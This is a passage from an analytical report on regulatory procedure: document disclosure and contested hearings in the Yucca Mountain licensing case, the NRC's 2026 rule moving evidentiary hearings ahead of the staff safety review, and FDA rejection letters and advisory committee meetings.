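In most US nuclear cases, the parties exchanged documents only after a hearing had begun. DOE expected to produce about 30 million pages on Yucca Mountain, and the NRC had only three years to decide on the application, so the NRC moved the exchange to before the application. Everyone involved would put their documents in a searchable public database, the Licensing Support Network. DOE had to certify that its collection was complete, and the NRC would not accept an application for review until at least six months later. Nevada, the nuclear industry and DOE all supported the six-month period. DOE told the NRC in 2000 that early access should produce "better focused contentions" and save time in the hearing.

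DOE had to publish the documents it meant to rely on, any relevant information that did not support its position, and all relevant reports and studies, including drafts it had circulated. It could withhold the text of a legally privileged document but still had to list it. The NRC then had 30 days to publish its own documents, and Nevada and the other likely parties had 90.

The local groups at Three Mile Island could not have asked for the NRC's warning memo, because they did not know it existed. An outsider can find such a memo in a searchable database by typing in the name of a component.

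DOE certified its document collection on 30 June 2004. Nevada challenged the certification twelve days later, and on 31 August a licensing board struck it down. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2004) explains that DOE had listed about 2.1 million documents but withheld the text of roughly half. DOE had not finished checking whether it had the right to withhold several hundred thousand of these, and it had marked messages about a pool party and a bachelor party as privileged. When Nevada's lawyers searched for the corrosion of Alloy 22, the metal DOE had chosen for the waste containers, they got 9,261 results, and the first 4,876 had no text.

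DOE also had ten million e-mails on backup tapes. It had reviewed the six million written by people still working on the project but left out the other four million, arguing that it did not have to search its archives exhaustively. About a tenth of the reviewed e-mails had turned out to be potentially relevant, so the board estimated that DOE was leaving out around 400,000 more. The board added that such e-mails often contain "unvarnished information".

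The board agreed with DOE that nobody could assemble a collection of this size without mistakes, and asked only for a good-faith effort. But DOE had chosen the certification date itself, after more than fifteen years to prepare. A month before the certification, its inspector general had reported that most of the documents still needed screening. DOE (2004) appealed only a separate part of the ruling, which required the network's administrator to index the documents before DOE could certify.

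DOE had planned to apply in late December 2004, according to *Licensing Support Network Certification*. It applied on 3 June 2008, almost three and a half years late, but the ruling probably accounts for only a small part of that. DOE's reviewers were checking about 20,000 documents a day for privilege, so they could have cleared several hundred thousand in a few weeks. The e-mails would have taken longer, and the six months would then have started again, which suggests that the ruling caused a delay of perhaps a year. DOE had also missed a legal deadline to apply in 2002, long before Nevada's challenge, and the EPA did not finish revising its radiation limits until October 2008.

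### The objections of 2008

The application was 8,600 pages long. On 8 September 2008 the NRC's staff accepted it as complete enough to review, a step called docketing. Opponents had sixty days from a notice in October to file objections, and the staff did not finish their evaluation until years later.

Twelve petitioners filed 318 objections, 229 of them from Nevada. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Identifying Participants and Admitted Contentions)* (2009) records that DOE opposed every petition. The NRC's staff agreed that Nevada should be a party but opposed most of its objections. The boards admitted 299 of the objections on 11 May 2009, according to the NRC's announcement, *Atomic Safety & Licensing Board Admits Eight Parties, 299 Contentions*. The Las Vegas Sun counted 222 from Nevada among those admitted.

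More than 100 of the objections concerned the computer model that DOE used to estimate radiation doses over many thousands of years. DOE argued that an opponent who found an error also had to show that it could push the dose over the legal limit. Nevada's experts replied that the errors might interact, and that only DOE could test the combinations because this would take thousands of changes to the model. DOE pointed out that it had held a tutorial for Nevada and that the model ran on Nevada's computers. The boards considered this a factual dispute they could not settle before a hearing. In any case, the NRC's rules set standards for the model as well as the dose, so an opponent needed only a well-supported claim that DOE had broken one of them. Disclosure has a limit here, because an applicant can hand over a whole model and still be the only party with the staff and computing power to test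 it fully.

The commissioners upheld most of the boards' decisions in June 2009, according to the NRC's *Commission Acts on High Level Waste Contention Appeals* (2009), but they rejected two of Nevada's objections about DOE's competence and integrity. In one, Nevada had cited at least forty documents to argue that DOE put its schedule ahead of safety. DOE had replied that its character was not open to challenge because Congress had named it as the applicant. The board had answered that Congress chose who would apply but left the NRC to decide whether that applicant deserved a licence.

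### An objection about drip shields

Water seeping through the mountain could corrode the waste containers, so DOE planned to cover them with titanium drip shields. It would install the shields about a hundred years later, after all the waste was underground and just before closing the repository. DOE assumed in its safety calculations that the shields would be in place.

In an objection numbered NEV-SAFETY-130, Nevada argued that DOE should leave the shields out of its calculations, or at least calculate what would happen without them, because nobody had ever designed such shields in detail, built a prototype or installed one. Nevada supported this with more than six pages of technical argument about manufacturing, the supply of materials, the machinery for installing the shields and the danger that the tunnels would collapse first. In a related objection, it argued that if installation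 failed after a century, DOE could make the repository safe only by removing the waste, which would put workers at risk. The industry, by contrast, claimed that the shields were unnecessary, and its claim appears in a list of admitted objections filed by Eureka County (2009).

Nevada also challenged the plan on legal grounds and lost in December 2010. The NRC required the repository to have several barriers, but the board ruled that DOE did not have to calculate how the repository would perform without the shields. The board also ruled that the NRC did not have to find, before construction, that DOE had met the conditions for a completed repository. It left open the factual question of whether the repository's safety depended entirely on a single barrier.

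DOE, the NRC's staff and Nevada then disagreed about what remained of the objection. State of Nevada (2011) compared the shields to an anti-gravity machine, arguing that even if DOE did not have to calculate what would happen without the machine, opponents could still ask whether anyone could build one. That seems a fair reading of the ruling, though it comes from the side that had just lost.

DOE's plan would put officials under the kind of pressure Justice Douglas described in the Fermi case, except that all the waste would already be underground.

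### The withdrawal and the unfinished hearing

The Obama administration opposed the repository, and in March 2010 DOE asked to withdraw its own application. An NRC licensing board refused in June, ruling that DOE lacked the authority to do so. With money running out, the NRC suspended the case in 2011. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* describes what followed. In 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume work with its leftover funds, while acknowledging that they would not pay for the whole review. The NRC staff finished their safety evaluation in 2015 and concluded that the application met the NRC's requirements except those on land ownership and certain water rights, which Nevada's state engineer had denied DOE.

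The staff's evaluation is the closest thing to a safety verdict, and it favours DOE. But the staff could not authorise construction while the hearing was unfinished, and no board had heard Nevada's witnesses or let the state's lawyers question DOE's witnesses. The evaluation is good evidence that the design could satisfy the regulator's engineers, but we cannot infer from it whether the drip shield objection or DOE's answers would have held up at a hearing.

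Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the site, and the hearing remains suspended. Meanwhile, more than 95,000 metric tons of nuclear waste have accumulated around the country, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026). In July 2026 DOE announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho, any of which might host a waste site. A spokesperson said that Congress would probably have to change the law that makes Yucca Mountain the only option. The Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository 'remains dead'* describes a bill that would change that law and end the licensing case.

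Late disclosure has already caused a dispute in the new search. *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, in Homeland Security News Wire, reports that West Virginia submitted a proposal offering a quarry near Harpers Ferry before people living nearby knew about it. Residents objected, and the governor withdrew the state from consideration.

### Whether early disclosure sharpened the objections

The large number of objections is poor evidence that disclosure led to more disputes, because an advisory board had wanted each objection to raise a single issue, and DOE agreed. A complaint that opponents elsewhere might have filed as one broad objection could become ten here. Before the application, the likely parties had told the board to expect even more objections than were eventually filed. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum (Requesting Input from Potential Parties on Format for Contentions)*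 (2008) gives the forecast as 650 or more, five times the largest number in any NRC case since 1989.

The boards admitted about 94% of the objections, a far larger share than in the McGuire case. Nevada's objection to DOE's climate forecast shows how specific the objections could be. DOE had used past climate patterns to predict how much water would enter the mountain over the next 10,000 years. Nevada argued that the forecast ignored rising carbon dioxide. It cited rival studies, and a British environmental scientist endorsed its argument in a sworn statement. It also cited internal memos from the US Geological Survey as evidence that the study behind the forecast had not gone through a required outside review. Nevada would have struggled to make that last point if it had only had the published application.

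Nevada was an unusual opponent, with specialist lawyers, paid experts and more than twenty years to prepare. It might have written strong objections even without the database. Many of its points, including those about the drip shields, came directly from the application. Early disclosure probably made some objections sharper, but nobody can say how many. DOE's prediction that early disclosure would also shorten the hearing remains untested.

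DOE argued that the boards should hold opponents' objections to a higher standard because opponents had had so many of its documents for so long. The boards refused because the NRC had kept its ordinary standard when it created the database. If DOE had won, applicants in later cases could have made objections harder to file by disclosing more documents.

Opponents also had to publish their documents, which was hardest for the smallest groups. In May 2009, the boards would have admitted the Native Community Action Council and a group representing the Timbisha Shoshone Tribe as parties, but both had to wait because they had not shown that their documents were properly in the database.

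## The 2026 US rule that starts hearings before the regulator's review is done

Until 2026, opponents in a contested reactor case at the NRC filed their objections early, and a licensing board decided which ones to admit. The board then waited, often for a year or more, until the agency's staff had finished reviewing the application before hearing evidence. A rule that the NRC published on 3 November 2026 removes this wait. In cases that the agency announces from 3 December, the board will hear evidence as soon as practicable after it admits an objection, while the staff are still reviewing the application.

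Objectors at Sizewell B also had to argue about a design before the regulator had reached a final view on it, partly because the safety review ran late. The NRC deliberately starts hearings before its review is done, mainly to save time.

### Hearings under the 2004 rules

The AEC once believed that the Atomic Energy Act required a formal, trial-like hearing in every case. The NRC later decided that informal hearings satisfied the Act for nearly everything except uranium enrichment plants. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) was the last big step toward informal hearings before 2026. The agency took it because it expected a wave of applications for new plants and licence renewals. Under the informal procedure, the parties argue mainly in writing, with cross-examination only where the board needs it. Opponents would have struggled to repeat the months of questioning that Cherry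 and Ford managed in the emergency cooling hearings.

The 2004 rules reserved a trial-type hearing for reactor cases that depended on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motives. In the March 2026 proposal that led to the new rule, the NRC (2026) reported that no case had ever used it.

To speed cases up, the NRC (2005) adopted "model milestones", a timetable that boards had to use as a starting point when they planned a case. The milestones were not binding, and the NRC conceded in 2026 that cases sometimes overran them substantially. Nuclear News' *NRC shares details on proposed rules to streamline hearing timelines* (2026) gives the staff's estimates of how long the stages used to take. A ruling on the objections came five and a half months after the public notice of a hearing, the wait for the staff's review lasted a year or more, and the evidence stage took another nine months.

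### Issues already closed when the hearing starts

The NRC can also settle questions before anyone proposes a particular plant. Certifying a design under Part 52 settles design issues, as does a manufacturing licence, which approves a reactor for factory production. An early site permit settles questions about a location, such as its suitability for a reactor, but leaves the design open. An opponent needs a waiver of the rule to reopen any of these issues in a later case.

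The NRC also issues "standard design approvals". Unlike certifications, these are not binding in a hearing, so opponents can still dispute the design there.

A company that combines a certified design with an early site permit has many of the large questions settled before its own hearing. This is the most complete form of prior resolution in US nuclear law, and the 2026 rule adds an incentive to use it by normally putting cases with a certified design on a faster track. The March proposal would have given opponents of such a plant 45 days to write their objections, compared with 60 for a reactor with a new design. The shorter time is reasonable if the certification has dealt with the hard questions. But it also gives people who live near a proposed plant, and had no reason to follow a certification years earlier, less time to work out what they may still dispute.

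### Where the eighteen months came from

Before the 2026 rule, Congress set deadlines in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024 for some combined licences, which allow a company to build and run a reactor under one approval. The deadlines apply when a company wants to put a previously approved design on or next to an existing reactor site. The NRC must finish its safety and environmental reviews within 18 months of accepting such an application, complete any hearings within two years and decide within 25 months. That leaves about six months for a hearing after the staff finish their reviews.

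President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, removed that margin. It required the NRC to make a final decision on any new reactor within 18 months, and on an application to keep an existing one running within a year. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that Congress had allowed 25 months for new reactors. The order also required the agency to streamline its public hearings and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

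The NRC interpreted the new deadline as covering the board's decision but not any appeal. By default, a board's decision takes effect immediately, even if the losing side appeals. The company may therefore have already started building by the time an intervenor wins on appeal, which is the momentum Justice Douglas worried about in the Fermi case.

### What the NRC adopted

The rule sorts most licensing cases into three tracks. The table follows a law firm's summary in the National Law Review.

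| Track | Typical applications | Expected length of the hearing process |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors without a certified design; some enrichment and waste facilities | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Focused | Reactors with a certified design; early site permits; licence renewals and amendments | About 11 to 13.5 months |
| Expedited | Certain increases in a reactor's power and other narrow changes | Under 6 months |

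The Vanguard USA (2026) reports the limits as 18, 12 and 6 months. The National Law Review's summary, which cites the published rule page by page, treats 18 and 12 months as the usual schedules for reviewing the whole application. This reading seems more likely, because the agency wants the hearing to finish before the review ends. The tracks do not cover a waste repository such as Yucca Mountain, or the last hearing before a Part 52 reactor starts up.

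The basic test for admitting an objection stays the same, but intervenors must now also name the legal requirement that the application allegedly breaks and state whether the application leaves something out or covers it inadequately. In the pump example from the start of the report, a group claiming that the backup pump was too weak would also have to identify the cooling regulation and explain whether the applicant had ignored the failed test or answered it badly. Most competent petitions already did something like this, but a small group without a lawyer may find the new requirements harder to meet.

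The NRC also abolished the hearing file, the documents about the application that its staff had to assemble for the parties. In March it had justified lighter disclosure by pointing out that far more information was now available, and many of the relevant documents are in its public database anyway. The final rule also confirms that parties need not disclose non-public drafts and certain internal communications. This may change little, since parties mostly left them out already. But such documents were very important in earlier disputes. Rosen and Colmar's memo on emergency cooling and Novak's warning, before Three Mile Island, about the misleading water level were both internal. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, DOE had to publish even the drafts of reports it had circulated.

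Every hearing notice must give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". Anyone who raises a new issue after that date must meet the standard for reopening a closed record. The NRC explained in March that such a late objection must be timely, address a significant issue and show that it would probably change the outcome. Normally an objector has to show only a real dispute worth hearing.

The NRC says that without a cut-off, opponents could keep a case open by filing one objection after another, even if the board admitted none of them. Under earlier decisions, the record sometimes closed sooner, for instance once a board had rejected every objection in the case. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that people must have at least one chance to join a hearing before the tougher standard applies. The NRC argues that its new schedule meets this condition because the record stays open well after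 the first deadline for objections.

### The proposals it dropped

The NRC abandoned two parts of the March proposal. One would have barred citizens' groups, companies and local governments from appearing at hearings without a lawyer, although individuals could still have represented themselves. The agency had complained that non-lawyers often misunderstood its procedures and made arguments that a board could not consider. The Catawba group that lost its chance to present evidence in 1974 had misunderstood a rule, which gives the complaint some support. But the ban would have shut out any such group that could not find a lawyer. According to The Vanguard USA, the NRC dropped the idea after public comments.

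The other would have made the parties argue the substance of an objection before the board decided whether to admit it. The applicant would have had to answer each objection with evidence and sworn statements, and the objector could have replied with more. The NRC expected this to produce a shorter and better focused hearing. But the objector would have had seven days to reply, which is very little time to get an expert to study an engineering analysis and draft a sworn response.

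In March the agency expected most cases to take 8 to 14 months, and in November it expected 11 to 13.5 months. The higher minimum may reflect the loss of this early exchange of evidence.

### An 18-month application under both procedures

Suppose a company applies to build a reactor of a new design, and the NRC announces the hearing on the day it accepts the application. The staff finish their safety evaluation in month 17, which leaves a month for the final decision. The old timings below are the staff's estimates. The new timings combine the filing deadlines in the March proposal with the total the NRC gave in November, so an actual case could differ by some weeks.

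| | Old procedure | New procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents file objections | Month 2 | Month 2 |
| Board rules on the objections | Month 5.5 | Month 4 |
| Evidence stage begins | Month 17 | Soon after month 4 |
| Board decides | Month 26 | Months 11 to 13.5 |
| Staff finish their safety evaluation | Month 17 | Month 17 |
| Earliest date for the permit | Month 26 | Month 18 |

Opponents have about the same information when they first object, whether hearings start before or after the NRC staff finish their review. They have the application and whatever else is public after two months, but not the staff's conclusions. The NRC has long expected them to study the public material and set out their claims, with support, at the outset.

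The difference comes when intervenors have to prove their claims. Under the old procedure, an intervenor could prepare its evidence using the staff's finished evaluation, the staff's questions to the applicant, and the changes the applicant had made in response. Under the new one, it has only the application and any staff questions and applicant answers the NRC has published by then. Matt Pociask, the agency's general counsel, estimated that a hearing could begin within weeks of the board admitting an objection. According to The Vanguard USA, he also said that the hearing would finish no later than the staff's technical review.

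Applications change during the NRC staff's review, as Cohen found, so a board that decides in month 12 may be judging a design that the applicant will alter in month 15. This weakens the NRC's possible reply that a licensing hearing is about the application, which the applicant has to defend whether or not the staff have finished.

In the backup pump example, the board hears about the failed test and accepts the applicant's calculation that less water is enough. Two months later the staff reject the calculation, and the applicant substitutes a different pump, which passes a new test under conditions that the residents' engineer thinks are unrealistic. The residents must file a new objection because their complaint is now about a new test. If the completion date has passed, they must also show that the test would probably change the outcome of the case, though the applicant holds most of the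 data. Before 2026 they could have raised the matter on easier terms while the original dispute was still waiting for its hearing.

The same problem affects any objection that depends on the staff's evaluation. For example, the River Bend decision requires the staff to explain open generic issues in its evaluation, but in this timetable that explanation appears months after the board has decided.

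The March proposal tried to leave room for new information. An objector would have had 30 days to act on it, and the schedule allowed for a second complete hearing within the 18 months. But the NRC could have issued the licence while the board was still considering whether to accept a late objection, unless the objector won a stay. Under the agency's past decisions, a stay requires proof of imminent, certain and great harm, or a "virtual certainty" of winning.

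In the timetable, the hearing process ends more than a year sooner under the new sequence, but the permit comes only eight months sooner, because much of the old wait overlapped with the staff's review. A faster hearing alone would have saved four or five of those eight months. The March proposal allowed four to five months for the evidence stage, so if the board had waited for the staff's review and then taken that long, it would have decided in month 21 or 22. That is within the ADVANCE Act's limits but not the executive order's. Hearing the evidence early therefore saves the other three or four months, but the intervenor has to argue without the staff's evaluation.

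### The case for arguing earlier

Apart from any effect on schedules, early hearings have the advantage that the regulator's staff may not have made up their minds. By the time of a late hearing, the staff have usually taken the applicant's side, as Green complained in 1972. If the board hears an objection in month 6, the staff can still use what comes out, and the design is cheaper to change. The Kemeny Commission wanted somebody at hearings who had no earlier agreement with the applicant to defend, and early hearings might partly achieve this without a new office.

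Whether the rule works will depend on how NRC staff use their extra freedom. They can choose whether to take part in a hearing, and in March the NRC wanted to protect that choice so that they could keep their review on schedule. Staff with an 18-month deadline may prefer to leave the applicant to argue the case. The board would then have to judge a technical dispute with little help from the agency's engineers.

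The rule may also indirectly make the staff's reports less careful, since in Cotter's view the prospect of public scrutiny made them more careful. Previously, opponents could use the finished report to question the staff's reasoning at the hearing. Now the hearing will usually be over before the report exists. Anyone can still criticise the report, but a board is much less likely to make the staff respond.

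### The evidence on cost and delay

In its March proposal, the NRC estimated that the changes would save the public, industry and government $51.7 million between 2026 and 2030, or about $10 million a year. Discounted at 7%, the total is $39.6 million. These savings are useful to the people who pay for hearings but small for an industry in which one large reactor costs billions. The estimate is also for the rule as proposed, and the agency has since dropped the early exchange of evidence, one of its main ideas for shortening hearings.

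A better argument for the rule is that late reactors are costly. In the worked example, a contested permit under the old procedure would come eight months after the executive order's deadline, which would matter to a company paying interest on a large project. In its newsletter *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the new deadlines to require more work early in a case but make the schedule more certain for everyone.

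Evidence that opponents' hearings have often delayed reactors is much harder to find. Cohen and Gilinsky both doubted that they did in earlier decades, but that doesn't settle whether they would now. If the staff do finish reviewing a new reactor in 18 months, a nine-month hearing afterwards would make the process 50% longer.

Some of the procedures that the NRC proposed to abolish in March had imposed almost no burden. One let a board admit a person who had no legal standing but might help it reach a good decision. The agency found two cases since 2004 in which a board had used this power. In one, the Yucca Mountain case, the party turned out to have standing, and in the other the commissioners reversed the board. Abolishing such a rule simplifies the procedure but would do little to shorten cases.

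The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favours new reactors and faster licensing, told the NRC that the public should still be able to raise concerns in hearings. But it wanted the agency to tell boards to apply the admission rules strictly to objections filed after the cut-off date, and to exclude those that "would not significantly improve the license review". This test might exclude objections like those to emergency cooling in the 1970s, which influenced later rules more than the plants under review.

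The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, defended the rule as preserving public participation (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026)). That is fair with regard to admission, since the agency did not tighten the requirement for standing and still allows non-lawyers to take part. But an intervenor will have less material to draw on when it presents its case, and will face a harder test if the staff's evaluation contains something new. The NRC could reduce the problem by letting people object to new matters in the evaluation under the ordinary test for 30 days after it is published. This would delay a permit only when a board thought the objection deserved a hearing.

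No case has yet tested any of this. The National Law Review's summary expects the first ones to begin within a few months.

### The compulsory hearing and the advisory committee

The NRC changed two other checks on its staff in 2026. One was the hearing required at the end of a construction permit case, even if nobody objected.

Critics thought uncontested hearings wasted time. In 2007, an NRC task force recommended abolishing them. Third Way's *The NRC Needs Congress to Cut the Red Tape on Licensing Hearings* cites an Idaho National Laboratory study that found dropping them would let licensing finish four to seven months earlier. This is the clearest estimate of a hearing's effect on a licence date, but it covers only hearings in which the applicant has no opponent.

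The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule published in April, removed requirements for mandatory hearings that went beyond the Atomic Energy Act. In June a policy statement moved the hearing towards the start of a case and, according to Morgan Lewis, emphasised early public participation. The hearing becomes a public meeting run by the agency's staff. Nuclear News' *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026) reports that the change applies immediately, including to reactor applications already under review. According to the Exchange Monitor (2026), a bill in Congress would abolish uncontested hearings.

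An early meeting may be more useful to local people than a late one, because they can learn about the plant before the deadline for objections and while the design can still change. But the commissioners can't use an early meeting to check their staff's review, as they did with the late one, because the staff haven't done the review yet.

The other check is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The rule the NRC finalised in November will narrow the committee's work from February 2027, but the committee should still examine new power reactors because the 1957 law requires it. It may then be the only body outside the NRC's staff that routinely looks at a new reactor late in the review, but the NRC can disregard its advice.

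## Drug approval: closed review, public advisory meetings and published rejection letters

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines companies may sell. Unlike in the NRC's contested hearings, opponents of a drug cannot become parties, file contentions or cross-examine the company's witnesses. The FDA's staff and the company work through known problems in private, and a serious unresolved problem usually prevents approval. The FDA sometimes holds a public meeting of outside advisers before it decides. Since July 2025 it has also published many of its refusal letters, so outsiders can compare what it told a company with the company's public statements.

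### The private review

A company often begins talking with the FDA years before it applies for approval of a drug. It meets reviewers to discuss how to design its trials, and again shortly before it applies. The minutes of these meetings stay private. If the application is too weak or incomplete to review, the FDA can refuse to file it. Otherwise the reviewers examine it, and the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter". According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes More Than 200 Complete Response Letters (CRLs)* (2025), the letter identifies the deficiencies the FDA sees in the application. Many letters also suggest a remedy, such as another trial.

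The FDA sometimes approves a drug after sending a rejection letter. Of 61 applications that the agency initially turned down between 2008 and 2013, it later approved 25 (Pink Sheet, 2015).

This private review is closer to strict prior resolution than the NRC's licensing, which often deferred known questions. The FDA also faces less of the pressure that Justice Douglas described in the Fermi case. A drug company has usually spent heavily by the time it applies, but the FDA has not already approved half of the product, so it has fewer earlier decisions of its own to defend. However, it faces pressure that the AEC did not, from patients who have no good treatment.

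### What companies left out of their announcements

When a review is closed, as it was for the AI models that the US government cleared in 2026, the applicant may be the public's only source on what the reviewers found. Drug companies long argued that the FDA's rejection letters were confidential unless the companies chose to release them. In a study published in the *BMJ* in June 2015, Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and his colleagues checked how much the companies disclosed.

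The researchers searched company websites and the wider internet for a press release about each of the 61 refused applications (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2015). They then split every FDA letter and press release into separate statements, sorted these by subject, and checked which of the FDA's statements had a match in the company's press release.

For 11 of the 61 letters (18%), the company issued no press release. For another 13 (21%), it issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The FDA gave 687 reasons for refusal in the letters, and companies mentioned 93 of them (14%) in their press releases. The FDA often says that companies left out 85% of its concerns, a figure that counts only concerns about safety and effectiveness. It also says that when it asked for a new trial, companies didn't disclose this about 40% of the time. In seven letters, the FDA reported a higher death rate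 among patients who took the drug, but only one of the press releases mentioned it.

The 14% figure probably makes the companies look worse than they were, because a press release is short and a refusal letter may list manufacturing faults that few outsiders would care about. Leaving out the deaths and the new trials is much harder to excuse. Lurie's team worked for the FDA and judged the press releases against its letters, but this matters little for a study of whether companies passed on what the FDA had told them.

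Companies were only slightly more likely to disclose the FDA's reasons for rejecting a drug if an advisory committee had already discussed it in public. In the Pink Sheet table, they disclosed at least one reason for 22 of the 35 drugs that had gone to a committee (63%) and for 15 of the 26 that had not (58%). The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, but one might have expected companies to be much more open about problems already aired at a public meeting.

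FDA staff found an even larger gap between the agency's letters and companies' disclosures at the filing stage. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, examined 103 letters in which the agency had declined to start a review. Companies announced 16 of the letters and disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave. Most of the reasons were scientific rather than clerical.

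### Public meetings of outside advisers

An advisory committee consists mainly of independent doctors and scientists, with some members who represent patients, consumers or industry. The FDA and the company publish briefing documents, usually only a few days before the meeting. Both present their evidence at the meeting, and the advisers question them. Members of the public can often speak, though the company does not have to answer them. The committee usually votes, but the FDA does not have to follow the vote.

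Advisory committee meetings offer some of what a hearing does. They must be open to the public except in rare circumstances, and they can reveal trial results that would otherwise stay confidential. But the FDA generally chooses which drugs go to a committee and what question the committee answers, whereas an intervenor in a reactor case can raise an objection that the regulator would rather avoid.

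Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action agreed with 88% of the votes that the researchers could compare with it. For new drugs, the results depended on how long the researchers followed the FDA's decisions.

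| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The later totals are smaller because the researchers left out eight votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.

The FDA thus usually refused a drug, at least for a while, after its advisers voted against it, but it is less clear that the vote caused the refusal. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted the FDA's decision, or that the FDA may have arranged the meeting to favour the answer it wanted. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence could have appeared in that time, but the FDA seldom asked the advisers to look at it.

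The FDA's advisers voted to delay approving two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both without waiting. This resembles the Fermi permit, except that patients could start taking the drugs at once.

### Aducanumab

The best-known clash between the FDA and its advisers concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. After analyzing more of the data, it concluded that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other, and it applied for approval.

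The briefing documents for the November 2020 meeting revealed that the FDA's clinical reviewers found the successful trial persuasive, but its statistician did not think the evidence showed that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven advisers sided against the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. The FDA approved it anyway in June 2021, relying on the drug's ability to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of Alzheimer's patients. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

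Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The advisers could not stop the approval, but they and the briefing documents had given doctors and insurers a detailed public case against the drug that they could still use after the FDA approved it. It is hard to say how much this contributed to the drug's failure, because its price and side effects also counted against it.

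Few drugs now go before a public advisory committee. The committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. Over roughly the same period, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from more than half to 6% (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug review, said the agency wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs because he thought they were unnecessary.

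Published rejection letters are a poor substitute for public advisory meetings. They appear after the decision, too late to change it, and the FDA issues none for a drug that it approves on weak evidence at the first attempt. With letters but no meetings, the public would have learned about the statistician's doubts over aducanumab only after the approval, if at all.

### Publishing the letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed that the agency publish its rejection letters when it sent them, but the agency did not do so. Scott Gottlieb, who reconsidered the idea as commissioner, later said the obstacle was the staff time needed to remove confidential material, not the industry's objections. Josh Morrison, who runs a campaign group for people in medical trials, recounts this history in *An Incomplete Response*, published in Life Science Leader.

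On 10 July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 rejection letters and called this "radical transparency". All of them concerned drugs it had since approved. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most were already public in the agency's approval files. The more important release came in September, when the FDA published 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. It said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and private personal details, but keep the companies' names.

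By May 2026 the collection had grown to nearly 350 letters. According to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*, many were late and heavily redacted, and readers had to go through them file by file in a zipped folder. The article also reports an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies that found manufacturing problems in more than half of the refusals. An advisory meeting about whether a drug works might not cover these problems at all.

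The FDA did not keep its promise of prompt publication for long. In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the agency on behalf of an unnamed drug company, and the agency stopped releasing new letters. It confirmed the pause only in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*, and published 14 more letters within days. By then Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left. In October the agency restated its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent second pause. Five days later the FDA published a letter about a closely watched cancer drug.

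The FDA can stop and restart publication because it adopted the policy by announcement. It had planned to propose a formal rule in October 2026, and Makary had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. Until the FDA has a rule or that authority, a company awaiting a decision cannot know whether the agency will publish its reasons.

### Two accounts of one refusal

The cancer drug was ivonescimab, which Summit Therapeutics had licensed from the Chinese company Akeso and wanted to sell for a type of lung cancer. The main trial's two goals were to lengthen the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, and to lengthen overall survival. The drug met the first goal but narrowly missed the second. Patients who took it with chemotherapy lived for a median of 16.8 months, against 14 months for those on chemotherapy and a placebo.

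Summit Therapeutics announced the refusal on Sunday 15 November 2026. The company correctly gave the missed survival goal as the FDA's reason, and it described the drug's safety as "acceptable and manageable". The FDA published its letter two days later. According to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety*, the agency considered the benefit modest given the added risk of serious side effects. It also could not tell whether the result applied to Americans, because patients enrolled in China accounted for 93% of the cases in which the cancer grew or the patient died. The FDA had warned Summit about this in March 2023 and May 2025.

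Summit had also said that longer follow-up showed a "consistent" survival benefit, with a hazard ratio of 0.76 (an estimated 24% lower risk of death at any given time) in both Asian and western patients. BioSpace's *Summit's ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny*, an opinion piece by someone who works in healthcare banking, points out that the western figure came from only 165 patients. Its margin of error ran from 0.52 to 1.10, so the drug might have made no difference to these patients or slightly raised their risk of death. The FDA treated this analysis as exploratory.

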